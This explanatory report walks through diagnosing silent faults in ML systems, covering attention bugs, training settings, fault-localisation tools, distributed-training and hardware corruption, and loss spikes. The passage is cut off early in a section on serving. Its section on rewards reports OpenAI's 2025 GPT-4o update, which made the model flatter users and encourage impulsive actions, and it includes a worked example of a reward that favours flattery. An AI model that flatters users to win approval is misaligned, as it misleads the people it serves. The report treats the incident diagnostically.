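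*Why Attention Fails* (Jahan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examined 555 faults in models that use attention and classed 52% as specific to attention. Masks accounted for 25% of these attention-specific faults, and the steps that produce and divide up queries, keys and related values accounted for another 21.9%. Of the attention-specific faults, 63.8% caused visible errors, 21.9% were silent, and 14.2% appeared only after long use or in rare conditions. The study's Stack Overflow sample included only questions with accepted answers, as did the 2019 taxonomy's, so the study probably undercounts silent faults.

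One silent mistake in the attention formula is failing to divide each comparison score by the square root of the key's length before applying softmax. With keys of 64 numbers, the model should divide by 8. If one token's raw score is 8 higher than another's, the first should then get e¹, or about 2.7, times the weight of the second. Without the division, it gets e⁸, or about 3,000, times the weight, and the second token contributes almost nothing. Jahan and colleagues warn that such mistakes can look like overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data and does badly on new cases. Someone who mistook the fault for overfitting might spend weeks collecting more data.

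Errors also arise when engineers port a model, or rewrite its architecture for another library. Gu and colleagues studied 70 resolved silent errors in the serving programs vLLM and SGLang. Mistakes in defining or configuring the model accounted for 25.5% of the causes, although this category includes some faulty chat templates.

Google's Gemma 3 lost nearly 30% of its accuracy on a standard test when it ran in vLLM. Some of the model's layers should attend only to a window of recent tokens, while others should also attend to earlier ones, but vLLM applied the window to every layer. The answers were still fluent, but when asked for the cost of a food order, the faulty version gave a total of $45, while the reference version gave $20. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the fault. SGLang's version of Gemma 3 had a different fault, a window of the wrong size, and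 produced garbage.

A port of GLM-4.7-Flash to the program llama.cpp specified softmax where the model needed a sigmoid. Unsloth's *GLM-4.7-Flash*, a guide to running the model, says this caused repetitive and poor answers until a fix in January 2026. Users also had to download the model file again.

Reference code can also be wrong. In November 2025, DeepSeek announced that its demonstration code for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp contained an error that might have made the model worse. The model marks a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers. In one component, the code should have paired numbers from the two halves of a list, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) gives (1, 3) and (2, 4), but it paired neighbours, giving (1, 2) and (3, 4). Both versions produce output of the same shape, and an engineer who compared a port with the demonstration code would have mistaken the error for the correct design.

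The same mistake appeared in a vLLM project, where developers corrected it. In March 2026, the developer rjg-lyh reported in *Fix ds indexer accuracy problem caused by k rope* that a later change had accidentally deleted the corrected line, and the fault had to be fixed again.

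## Checking the training set-up and hyperparameters

Wrong training settings can make a network perform badly even when its architecture is sound. Eight choices govern a training run: the loss function, the optimiser, the learning rate, the batch size, the duration, the regularisation, the data split and the evaluation metric. A mistake in one of them rarely stops the program, so ML experts usually start by looking at the training and validation curves. The training curve shows the loss on the examples the model learns from, and the validation curve shows the loss on examples the team has set aside. Both are plotted over epochs, which are complete passes through the training data.

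### What each choice does to the curves

| Choice | Usual fault | Typical trace |
|---|---|---|
| Loss function | The formula does not fit the task, or weighs one kind of error far too heavily | The loss settles at an odd level, or falls while the predictions get no better |
| Optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes | It updates only some of the layers | The loss falls a little, then levels off |
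| Learning rate | Too high, or too low | The loss jumps about or grows; or both curves fall very slowly |
| Batch size, the number of examples per update | Too small, or too large | A jagged curve; or a smooth one that falls little in each epoch |
| Duration | Too short, or too long | Both curves are still falling at the end; or the validation loss has started to rise |
| Regularisation, measures such as dropout that discourage memorising | Too strong, or too weak | Both losses stay high; or the training loss is low and the validation loss much higher |
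| Data split | The same borrowers appear in both sets | The validation loss looks as good as the training loss, but live results are worse |
| Evaluation metric | It rewards the wrong behaviour | The metric looks excellent from the start and hardly moves |

Several faults produce the same pattern in the loss curves. If training and validation loss both stay high, the learning rate may be too low, the regularisation too strong, the run too short or the model too small. The curves narrow down the possible causes, and the expert then has to change one setting at a time. A healthy curve doesn't rule out a fault either, because, as *Plumbline* (2026) points out, a falling loss does not show whether a run is computing what the model's design specifies.

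*torchtest2* describes an optimiser fault that occurs when a programmer creates the optimiser and then replaces the network's last layer, a common way to adapt an existing model. The optimiser still holds the old layer's weights, so it never updates the new ones. The loss falls somewhat anyway because the other layers adjust. Comparing the weights before and after a single update exposes the fault.

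The metric can mislead in a similar way. If 95% of a lender's past borrowers repaid, a model that approves everyone is 95% accurate. The team may think training has succeeded even though the model identifies none of the defaults.

Validation scores also become too optimistic when a team uses them to choose between many settings. Suppose it tries 20 settings, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and measures each on 400 loans. Each score would have a standard deviation of two percentage points due to chance, so the highest would average about 84% if the errors were independent. The real inflation is smaller because all 20 models are tested on the same loans. To measure the chosen model fairly, the team needs a third set of loans that it did not use to make the choice.

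*Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) planted 27 kinds of fault in 59 programs from Stack Overflow to record what training faults look like. The dataset has 14,227 training runs, 9,845 of them faulty, in seven categories. In the median loss curves, a wrong loss function made the loss settle at a different level, and faults in activation functions kept it from converging within the 18 epochs shown. With hyperparameter faults, the loss started high but recovered within about seven epochs, so someone who looked only at the end of the curve could miss them. With faults in layers, optimisers and regularisation, the curves stayed close to those of the sound programs throughout.

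### Why a low learning rate is hard to recognise

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is f(w) = ½·10·w², which is lowest at w = 0. The gradient is 10w. Each training step subtracts the gradient times the learning rate η, so the new weight is w − 10ηw. Every step therefore multiplies w by 1 − 10η. If w starts at 1, the loss starts at 5.

| Learning rate | Each step multiplies w by | Loss after 10 steps | Steps to shrink w a hundredfold |
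|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 4.09 | 459 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 0.000005 | 7 |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | About 16,600 | Never |

With a learning rate of 0.15, the weight w changes sign at every step but halves in size, so training converges. At 0.25, w grows by half at each step, and anyone who looks at the loss curve will see that something is wrong. At 0.001, the loss falls smoothly, as it does in a healthy run, but too slowly.

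A team could easily mistake too few training steps for too little data. Say the lender trains for 10 epochs on 1,000 loans in batches of 100, which makes 100 steps, and the loss stops at 0.67. It then spends months collecting 4,000 more loans. Ten epochs now contain 500 steps, and the loss drops to 0.0002. In this example the extra steps caused the whole improvement, and 50 epochs on the original loans would have achieved the same. When a team tests whether more data help, it should keep the number of steps fixed. It can also check the loss curves, since too little data normally produces a low training loss with a much higher validation loss, whereas here the training loss itself was high.

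The same fault can make a model look too small. Real models have many weights, and the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. With a second weight, the loss in the example could be ½·10·w₁² + ½·0.1·w₂². If training starts at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 10, each weight contributes 5 to the starting loss of 10. With a learning rate of 0.001, the loss falls to 4.56 in the first 459 steps but only to 4.16 in the next 459. The curve seems to have levelled off, so a team might decide it needs a bigger network. With a rate of 0.15, the same model's loss falls almost to zero within the first 459 steps.

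A quick test is to rerun the same model on the same data with learning rates three and ten times higher, for the same number of steps. If the apparent floor moves, the model was not at its limit. The expert should also check whether the run has a warm-up, a period at the start when the learning rate rises from near zero. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* that a flat curve during warm-up need not mean that training has converged.

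### How automatic tools search for training faults

*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes several tools that apply rules written by people. DeepDiagnosis monitors the loss, weights and gradients during training for symptoms such as a loss that does not decrease, and suggests a change. UMLAUT also checks the program itself and settings such as the learning rate. Neuralint applies 23 rules to the program without training anything. The tools' fixed rules and thresholds may not suit an unfamiliar program.

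Other tools learn the symptoms from examples. DeepFD uses classifiers to identify the fault from 160 statistics extracted from a training run. The examples for these classifiers came from planting up to five faults in each of a set of working programs and training every version.

Planting a fault in this way is called mutation, and it can also help to locate a fault. If changing one setting turns a bad model into a good one, that setting may be the cause. To allow for chance differences between runs, Jahan trained each version in *Deep4ge* 15 times and kept a planted fault only if it changed accuracy by at least half a standard deviation and the difference was statistically significant.

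Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, compared five diagnostic tools on a faulty program from Stack Overflow. The program was meant to sort photographs of car crashes into minor, moderate and severe, but its accuracy was about 32%, roughly the same as guessing. It had one output instead of three, a sigmoid instead of a softmax, and a loss function for two classes. AutoTrainer and DeepLocalize found nothing. UMLAUT wrongly reported missing activation functions, and DeepFD missed the loss function fault. The researchers' own tool, DEFault, found all three faults by combining classifiers with an analysis of the code.

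### How accurate the tools are

On its own test set of planted faults, DEFault recognised faulty programs with 97% accuracy and named the category of fault with 92% accuracy. On 52 real faulty programs, it recognised 49 as faulty and named a correct category for 33, while DeepFD named a correct category for 27. *DeepFD* (2022) had reported the same share when the tool was new, about twice that of the best earlier tool. Naming any one of a program's faults counted as correct.

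The score of 49 out of 52 is weak evidence, because a tool that flagged every program as faulty would have scored 52. UMLAUT flagged 91% of the programs as faulty but assigned a correct category to only 27%.

*Deep4ge* contains a harder test on largely the same kind of data. Jahan kept all the runs of each program together, so the classifier was always tested on programs it had never seen. The best classifier's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.227 with the truth, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In naming the fault category, it had a macro-F1 score of 0.381 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.141 for guessing. It did best on faults in the initial weights, at 0.70, but scored 0.52 on hyperparameters, 0.08 on optimisers and 0 on activation functions.

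The gap between 97% and these results may be due to leakage. The DEFault study divided its runs 70–15–15 into training, validation and test sets. If versions of the same program were in both the training and test sets, the classifier could have recognised the program instead of the fault. The two studies also tuned their classifiers differently, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. A company using such a tool on a new program can expect results closer to the lower figures.

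*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compared four tools with GPT-4, a language model that read the code without running it, on 22 faulty programs. Thirteen had planted faults and nine came from real posts. Recall is the share of a program's faults that the tool identified.

| Tool | Recall against the recorded fix | Recall when other working fixes count |
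|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Neuralint | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The last column matters because a bad training set-up can often be fixed in many ways. By changing one setting at a time and retraining, the researchers found an average of 69 alternative fixes for each planted fault and 28 for each real one. In the learning-rate example, raising the rate and training for longer both work, so a tool that recommends either has given useful advice.

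GPT-4's lead is large, but it gave about 6.5 suggestions per program, and most of the fault types it named were not in the recorded fix. It did worst on the one real fault that consisted only of a wrong learning rate, which it named in one of ten attempts. This is understandable, since the right rate depends on how steep the loss is, which is seldom clear from the code alone. When the task was to repair the same program, GPT-4's settings cut the error from 7.20 to 4.16 on average. Random search, which tries settings for 20 times the original training time, cut it to 0.91, and the recorded fix cut it to 0.13.

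On most other programs, GPT-4 made better repairs. Its median repair was as good as the recorded fix, while random search achieved 55% of that improvement and AutoTrainer 18%. However, repairing a program does not require diagnosing it. GPT-4 repaired seven versions of a news classifier, each with a different planted fault, and all seven ended at 81% accuracy. It probably supplied good standard settings for a familiar task each time, without working out what was wrong. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its weaknesses may not apply to current models.

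### How real the benchmark faults are

One of the nine real faults came from a program that recognised handwritten digits with only 10% accuracy. The accepted answer on Stack Overflow attributed this to a probable typo that rescaled the training labels instead of the test data. Correcting it raised accuracy to 95%. Jahangirova and colleagues found that the benchmark's fix also changes two activation functions and the batch size. A tool that named only the typo would therefore get a recall of one third, even though its diagnosis was completely correct.

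None of the repair methods in the 2025 comparison got this program above 13%, because they could change the model and its settings but not how the data was prepared. More generally, Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) note in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* that most techniques for locating faults concentrate on the model itself.

In a revised version of their realism check, Jahangirova and colleagues accept 47 of 305 benchmark faults (15.4%), compared with 18.5% in the 2024 version. They could reproduce only 49 of the 90 faults they tried. In the DeepFD benchmark, which supplied the 52 real programs in the DEFault study, two of the 36 faults they analysed met all four conditions. Planted faults are easier to produce in large numbers, but a standard tool for planting them could recreate only 62 of the 305 benchmark faults.

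*torchtest2* runs 18 quick checks on one batch before training starts, including whether the initial loss matches that of equal guessing and whether the optimiser covers every layer. On 191 models of types that were new to it, it caught 78% of planted faults, compared with 48% for a tool that monitors training. But only 3 of 28 real silent faults in one collection, and 3 of 18 in another, were of a kind that such checks could detect. The checks are still worth running because they typically take about a second, but passing them doesn't rule out most real silent faults.

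### When the reward is the fault

Fine-tuning a language model often relies on people's ratings. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The training program then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores higher. This score is called the reward.

The reward serves the same purpose as the loss function, but a fault in it is harder to see. If the reward favours the wrong answers, the reward curve will still rise, because the model is learning to give those answers.

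*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, released on April 25, 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Among other changes, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

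This can happen when neither signal is broken. In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business plan. The main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of λ and the main signal a weight of 1 − λ, the candid answer's combined score is higher by 0.2 − 0.8λ, so training will favour the flattering answer once λ exceeds 0.25.

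OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. The update did well in offline tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But a trial that measures whether users like the answers can't expose a reward that values their approval too highly. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead with the release. It changed the model's instructions on April 27 to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day. Both steps were mitigations, because the reward would produce the same fault in the next model if left unchanged. OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

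To check for this kind of fault, an ML expert can read the answers with the highest rewards and look for unintended habits, such as flattery or needless length. The expert can also score the model on something the reward leaves out, and retrain with one reward signal removed at a time. A data engineer should confirm that each rating is attached to the right answer, because a script that swaps the preferred and rejected answers would train the model to do the opposite of what people wanted. If the ratings are matched correctly, someone still has to decide what a good answer is, which may take a subject expert.

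### What ML experts and AI agents can do

The tools in the comparisons above take the objective as given. If the lender's new loss function penalises a missed default 50 times as heavily as a lost customer, a tool can find the learning rate that minimises that loss, but approvals will still collapse. An ML expert can trace the collapse to the 50-fold penalty, although choosing the right penalty is partly a business decision. The expert also has to judge which experiments are worth running, since trying 20 learning rates is easy when each training run takes five minutes but infeasible when it takes three months.

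AI models can already interpret training curves to some extent. Zhao and colleagues gave 11 language models the first 20% of real training runs, along with the settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. On a scale where 0 means repeating the last value and 1 is a perfect forecast, the best model scored 0.66 on loss curves, barely ahead of a curve-fitting method at 0.62. On the noisier reward curves, the best model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13. In a separate test, nine models had to match curves to the two settings that produced them. The five strongest were right more than 80% of the time, but three did no better than chance. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail, so an agent's forecast is not yet a good reason to skip monitoring.

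Including related past runs in the request cut the error on loss curves by 39%. A lender that stores the curves, settings and code of every run will make diagnosis easier for its experts and any agent they use.

Agents have also helped to diagnose faults in a very large run. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes the training of a language model with 30 billion parameters. The model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A penalty during training discourages it from overusing some experts. In a pilot run, agents that monitored internal measurements found severe imbalance between experts in two layers, while the average across layers looked normal. The developers traced the problem to a change in the training infrastructure that interacted with the optimiser's settings, and they write that no single team could have solved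 it. In about a month, people and agents together resolved five problems that crossed team boundaries. The developers did not compare this with the work of a team without agents, so the report can't show how much of the speed was due to the agents.

*Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents more strictly, but on faults in the weights of trained networks rather than in training settings. Each of the 42 networks had two or three planted faults, and correcting only one recovered less than 20% of the lost performance. With 25 minutes per network, GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, while most of the 19 models recovered between 10% and 38%. Most agents found the faults, but they often made a correct repair, saw no improvement in the score and undid it. In a training run with two bad settings, it is likewise worth keeping a corrected learning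 rate while testing the next suspect setting.

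## Checking the hardware and libraries that run training

A correct model with sound settings can still train wrongly if the processors or the libraries that do the arithmetic are faulty. The risk is greater when developers split the work over many processors, which have to exchange results at every step. A lender that trains a small credit model on one machine avoids most of these faults, but it could run into them if it fine-tunes a language model on eight GPUs.

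### How copies of a model drift apart

Developers split training in three main ways, and often combine them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, explains how much memory and communication each one requires. In data parallelism, each GPU processes a different part of the batch. In the simplest version, every GPU holds a full copy of the model, and the GPUs average their gradients at each step so that all copies change in the same way. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of each large table of weights and computes part of every layer. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a group of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next GPU.

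Suppose two GPUs each hold a copy of a weight that equals 1.0. The learning rate is 0.1, and their parts of the batch give gradients of 2 and 4. If the GPUs average these to 3, both copies become 0.7. If the software skips this synchronisation, one copy becomes 0.8 and the other 0.6. The GPUs are then training different models, but nothing crashes and the average loss over the two may look normal.

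The developers of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, had this problem in 2022. Their software split most layers between GPUs but gave each GPU its own copy of some small layers that keep values in a steady range. It also used gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set size. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that a bug in the DeepSpeed library clipped the copied layers' gradients on the first GPU only, so the copies stopped matching. The loss looked normal. The developers noticed the problem after 10 days, while investigating another error, and needed 9 more days to merge the copies and limit the damage.

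To measure the harm, the researchers reproduced the bug in a small model. Merging the model's copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

An extra synchronisation can be just as harmful. *Plumbline*, which describes Amazon's system for validating training, reports a case in which eight GPUs summed their parts of a gradient and then summed the eight identical totals, so some weights received eight times the correct gradient.

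### TTrace: comparing with a single GPU

A distributed run should compute the same numbers as a single GPU, apart from rounding differences. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks this before a long run starts. The tool needs a trusted program that trains a small version of the model on one GPU.

TTrace first measures how much difference rounding can make. It runs the trusted program twice, the second time with random changes to the input about as large as one rounding error, and records how much each intermediate tensor changes. This gives each tensor its own threshold, which is necessary because rounding errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers and some parts of the model use less precise numbers than others.

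The user then writes short annotations describing how the distributed program splits each tensor. TTrace gives both programs the same starting weights and data, runs each for one training step, and records the inputs, outputs and gradients of each module (a layer or part of one). It reassembles the tensors split across GPUs and computes the relative difference ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖, where A is the trusted tensor, B is the distributed one, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares.

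For example, if the trusted tensor is (3, 4), its size is 5. If the slightly changed input gives (3, 4.02), rounding can explain a difference of about 0.02/5, or 0.4%. If the distributed program gives (3, 2), the difference is 2/5, or 40%, which points to a fault.

A fault in the first module also makes the results of later modules wrong. To find the faulty module, TTrace overwrites each module's inputs with the same values in the two programs it compares. Only the faulty module's outputs then differ between the programs.

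In one test, a distributed program looked up the wrong embeddings for some tokens. Its loss took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3% from the correct program's. TTrace identified the fault in 54 seconds.

TTrace detected 14 silent bugs in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's framework for distributed training, and a companion library. Eleven were known from public reports. The other three were new, and NVIDIA confirmed them. Eight of the 14 bugs were wrong computations, four were wrong exchanges between GPUs, and two were missed synchronisations. The researchers plotted the errors from two of the bugs, which were about 100 times as large as rounding errors.

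The margin between runs with and without a defect can be much narrower. *Plumbline* describes a similar one-step comparison, which fails any gradient whose error is more than 4 times the measured noise. In runs with no known defect, the error reached 3.44 times the noise, while the smallest error from a known defect was 4.35 times. A one-step check on a small model also can't reveal faults that appear only in the full model or after many steps.

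TrainVerify (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) formally proves that a plan for splitting training across processors is mathematically equivalent to the original model. The proof covers only the plan, so a defective processor could still give wrong results.

Weights can also go wrong when a program loads, updates or restores them. Amazon's system found 61 problems while preparing five new models for training on three frameworks. Of these, 32 were silent, including at least 16 in runs that had passed checks for stable training. In one case, the loading code swapped the rows and columns of some weight matrices. The matrices were square, so their shapes still matched. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 and then fell, as it would in a healthy run. An ML expert who knew the right starting value would have seen the fault at the first step.

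In another case, the framework stored weights in a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008. With a learning rate of 0.000005, most updates were too small to change the stored values. The loss again looked normal, but 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed did not.

### TrainCheck: learning the rules of a healthy run

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built TrainCheck, which infers rules from examples of healthy training programs and checks a new job against those rules while it runs. Unlike TTrace, TrainCheck does not need a trusted version of the model, and the example programs need not train the same model as the new job.

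TrainCheck first records which functions each healthy program calls and how the weights change. It then uses five templates to generate possible rules, such as "these two values should be equal" or "this call should change the weights". For each possible rule, it looks for a condition that separates the recorded cases that obey the rule from those that break it. If it can't find one, it drops the rule.

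The condition matters because many useful rules apply only in special cases. In the recordings for BLOOM's framework, the rule that weights should match across GPUs failed 38 times for each time it held, because the software splits most weights on purpose. A tool that kept only rules with few exceptions would have discarded this one. TrainCheck used a run on two GPUs to find that the rule holds for weights the software copies instead of splitting. In a reproduction of the BLOOM fault, TrainCheck raised an alarm one step after clipping began.

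The researchers tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors. It caught 18 within one step of the fault taking effect, while methods that monitor the loss and similar measures caught 2 combined. Its report identified the exact cause in 10 of the 18 cases and came close in the other 8. It missed a trainer that stopped too early and a fault in the code that saves the model, because neither changed the values it was tracking. It also helped find six new bugs. The researchers deliberately left out poor choices of hyperparameters, so passing these checks doesn't show that the learning rate is well chosen.

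### Processors that compute wrong answers

In silent data corruption, defective hardware produces a wrong result without an error signal. It is rare on any one processor, but large training runs use thousands of them. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that it caused 1.4% of unexpected GPU interruptions when Meta trained Llama 3, a figure that covers only detected cases. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), Google's Gemini team estimated that it could affect training every one to two weeks.

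*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The researchers paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both. A compiler fixed the order of calculations, so healthy servers always produced identical results and any difference came from corruption. The researchers then copied correct values to the defective server at different points to separate immediate effects from those that build up.

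| What they corrected | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The output of each main part of a layer | Share of wrong values | None on three servers; up to 2.9% on the worst |
| The weights after each step | Error in the gradient | At most 5.1% of the true gradient's size |
| Nothing | Weights and loss over a training run | The weights drifted away from the correct ones, but the loss looked identical |

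A defective server can produce different weights from a healthy one without making the model worse. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing language model, most defective servers produced models about as accurate as those from healthy servers. The models' answers differed no more than they would have if the training data had come in another order. But on one defective server, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the final model scored 0% on a reading test called CosmosQA. The model had scored 56% before fine-tuning, and it scored 91% when fine-tuned on a healthy server.

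These results come from short runs on single servers, so they don't show how much one bad server among thousands would harm a run that lasts months. The effects were probably easier to see than they would be in a large run, because each model trained entirely on a defective server.

Checking for corruption can also make it less frequent. One server rarely made mistakes when the researchers compared results after every part of a layer, but it made them at every step when they compared results only once per step. The frequent comparisons had left its processors less busy. An operations engineer should therefore test a suspect machine under full load and compare its results with known correct ones.

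Ma and colleagues tried to catch corruption during a run by adding checksums to the calculations, but the checksums did not detect it reliably. They suggest having spare processors repeat part of the work at each step. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, use a method that needs less computation. It looks for suspicious weight updates and recomputes only those steps. The method worked in tests on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but they had injected the faults themselves. *TrainSDC* notes that some large errors fade while others do lasting damage, so the size of the first error is a poor guide to the harm.

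### Bugs in frameworks and compilers

Three studies of known bugs show where else to look. Their percentages cover only the bugs that researchers could collect and explain, so they don't measure how often each kind of bug occurs in a typical training run.

| Study | Sample | Main locations or causes |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang, Zhou and colleagues | 88 silent errors in training | User code 32%, framework 32%, mathematical operations 12%, hardware 12%, compiler 8% |
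| Yu and colleagues | 308 bugs in DeepSpeed (168), Colossal-AI (131) and Megatron-LM (9) | Misused functions, wrong configuration, incorrect implementation, missing checks on inputs or conditions |
| Li and colleagues | 116 silent bugs in PyTorch's compiler | Translation of operations 37.9%, memory 33.6%, capture of the model's structure 19.8% |

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, also identified four causes of bugs that arise from distributing the work: putting data on the wrong device, faulty communication, mishandled pieces of tensors, and processes that interfere with each other. Almost every cause in the study could produce any of the four most common symptoms: crashes, wrong results, failed installations and poor performance. In one case, users saw warnings about a feature they had switched off. The actual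 fault was that the framework mixed up two 16-bit number formats when it sent data between GPUs.

Reproducing such bugs can take a lot of hardware and time. One appeared only with a large model on eight high-end GPUs, and a user with less hardware waited an hour without seeing it. But the repairs were often small, and 48% changed ten lines or fewer.

A compiler translates a model's code into a faster form. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest group of bugs, 21.6%, involved operations that overwrite a tensor in place. The compiler often lost track of which variables shared memory, so a change to one did not reach another. A compiler bug also stopped OLMo, a large language model, from converging in training. A fault in a different compiler made some of Claude's answers worse in live use.

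Engineers can check for compiler bugs by running the model with and without the compiler and comparing the results, but one comparison may miss a bug. In one example from the study, a small model should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on six successive calls, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 because it reused an outdated version of the calculation. A test that stopped after four calls would have passed. Five existing testing tools together found only 33.8% of the bugs in the researchers' benchmark.

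Running the same code on different hardware is an even weaker test of a library. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* reports 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch, and comparing CPU and GPU results could not detect 96% of them. About three-quarters had been in the library for more than three years, so going back to last month's version would not have removed them.

### Diagnosing a sudden jump in the loss

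A jump in the loss can come from a data batch, the learning rate, a faulty machine or a library update. It can also be harmless. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2-Horizon developers' report on an earlier model, defines a jump as a loss that exceeds the recent median by more than five times the usual fluctuation. In K2-Horizon's largest run, the loss once rose from 0.89 to 1.07, about 15 times the usual fluctuation, and recovered after a single step. Another time it rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and the developers went back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state).

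An ML expert should first judge whether the loss curve is abnormal. *COPUS* (2026) explains that a planned increase in batch size can make the loss jump briefly, because the learning rate rises with the batch size before the optimiser's running averages catch up. Changing the data can raise the loss for much longer. When the K2-Horizon developers switched to a new mixture of text, the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 and was still 0.98 at the end of that phase.

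If the jump has no such explanation and doesn't fade, the team should save the logs and replay the run from a checkpoint before the jump. The tests below change one thing at a time. If a library update came just before the jump, the team should start with the third test.

| Replay | If the jump disappears | If it returns | Who is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same machines, data, settings and software, several times | Suspect a machine that fails intermittently, or chance | The cause is repeatable | Operations engineer |
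| Different machines of the same type | Suspect the original machines and test them under full load | Suspect the software, data or settings | Operations engineer |
| Earlier library versions, then with the compiler off | Suspect the update or the compiler | An older library bug is still possible | Both |
| Without the suspect batch | Inspect the batch, then try it from an earlier checkpoint | That batch is not the only cause | ML expert, with a data engineer |
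| Lower learning rate | Training was probably unstable at the old rate | Look again for a fault in the software or data | ML expert |

One clean replay on new machines is only weak evidence that the original machines caused the jump. If the jump returned in five out of six replays on the original machines, a single replay on new ones would be clean by chance about one time in six. Three clean replays in a row would happen by chance only about once in 200 attempts.

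A loss spike that recurs at the same data batch may have causes besides the batch. Near step 199,555 of K2-Horizon's largest run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 jumped again at almost the same place. After the developers went back to step 196,000, training passed that point without trouble. If it read the same data in the same order, the batch alone can't have caused the jumps, and the state of the weights and optimiser must have mattered too.

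Skipping the batch that triggers a jump in the loss can help training continue, but it doesn't identify the cause. According to *COPUS*, the developers of Google's PaLM model got past roughly 20 jumps by going back about 100 steps and skipping the data that had triggered them. In experiments reported in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), skipping such batches only delayed the next jump.

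Lowering the learning rate can hide the cause of jumps in the loss. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a search for the cause of such jumps in MIST, a group of chemistry models. The jumps occurred on several supercomputers, with three types of GPU and with different tokenisers, and the team could not trace them to any item of data. A much lower learning rate prevented them but left the model with a higher final loss.

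Library updates are often suspected of causing faults in long runs, because teams keep changing the code. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes continual updates to user code during months-long training.

Restarting a run, the simplest response, can be automated, but the automation still depends on both kinds of knowledge. K2-Horizon's monitor checks the loss every 30 minutes and restarts the run from a recent checkpoint when the loss stays too high. Its looser test sends an alert when five losses in a row exceed 0.95 and at least one exceeds 0.99. Those limits would have triggered repeated alerts during the healthy run on the new data, so someone who knows what the loss curve should look like has to adjust the limits.

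Restarting also fails if the checkpoint itself leads to the jump. Near step 200,520, the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times and got past that point only after a rollback to step 200,000. The developers deliberately allow such loops so that repeated failures alert an engineer, who decides how far back to go. That decision requires understanding training. But an ML expert who can't move the job or test the machines might lower the learning rate, see the jump disappear by chance, and leave a defective server in the run.

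## Checking the serving system and the settings around the model

A model with no training faults can still give bad answers because of a fault in the serving system or in the settings around the model, such as its written instructions and the amount of reasoning it does by default. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of both kinds of fault. In 2025, three faults in its serving system made Claude, its family of language models, give worse answers. Users made much the same complaint in 2026, but that time the serving system was sound and the faults were in a program that calls the model.

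### The path of a request

Suppose the lender adds a chat assistant, built on a language model, that tells applicants what has happened to their application. Routing determines which server handles each question. A load balancer spreads requests over the available machines, and a router may also select a group of servers by model or conversation length. Prompt assembly joins the standing instructions (the system prompt), the applicant's record, the earlier messages and the new question into one text. The lender's own program usually does part of this assembly before sending the request to the provider, so an assembly fault can be in the lender's program or the provider's system.

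The model then computes a probability for every possible next token. If the record shows an approval, the probabilities after "Your loan was" might be 90% for "approved", 8% for "declined", 1.5% for "pending" and 0.5% for all other tokens combined.

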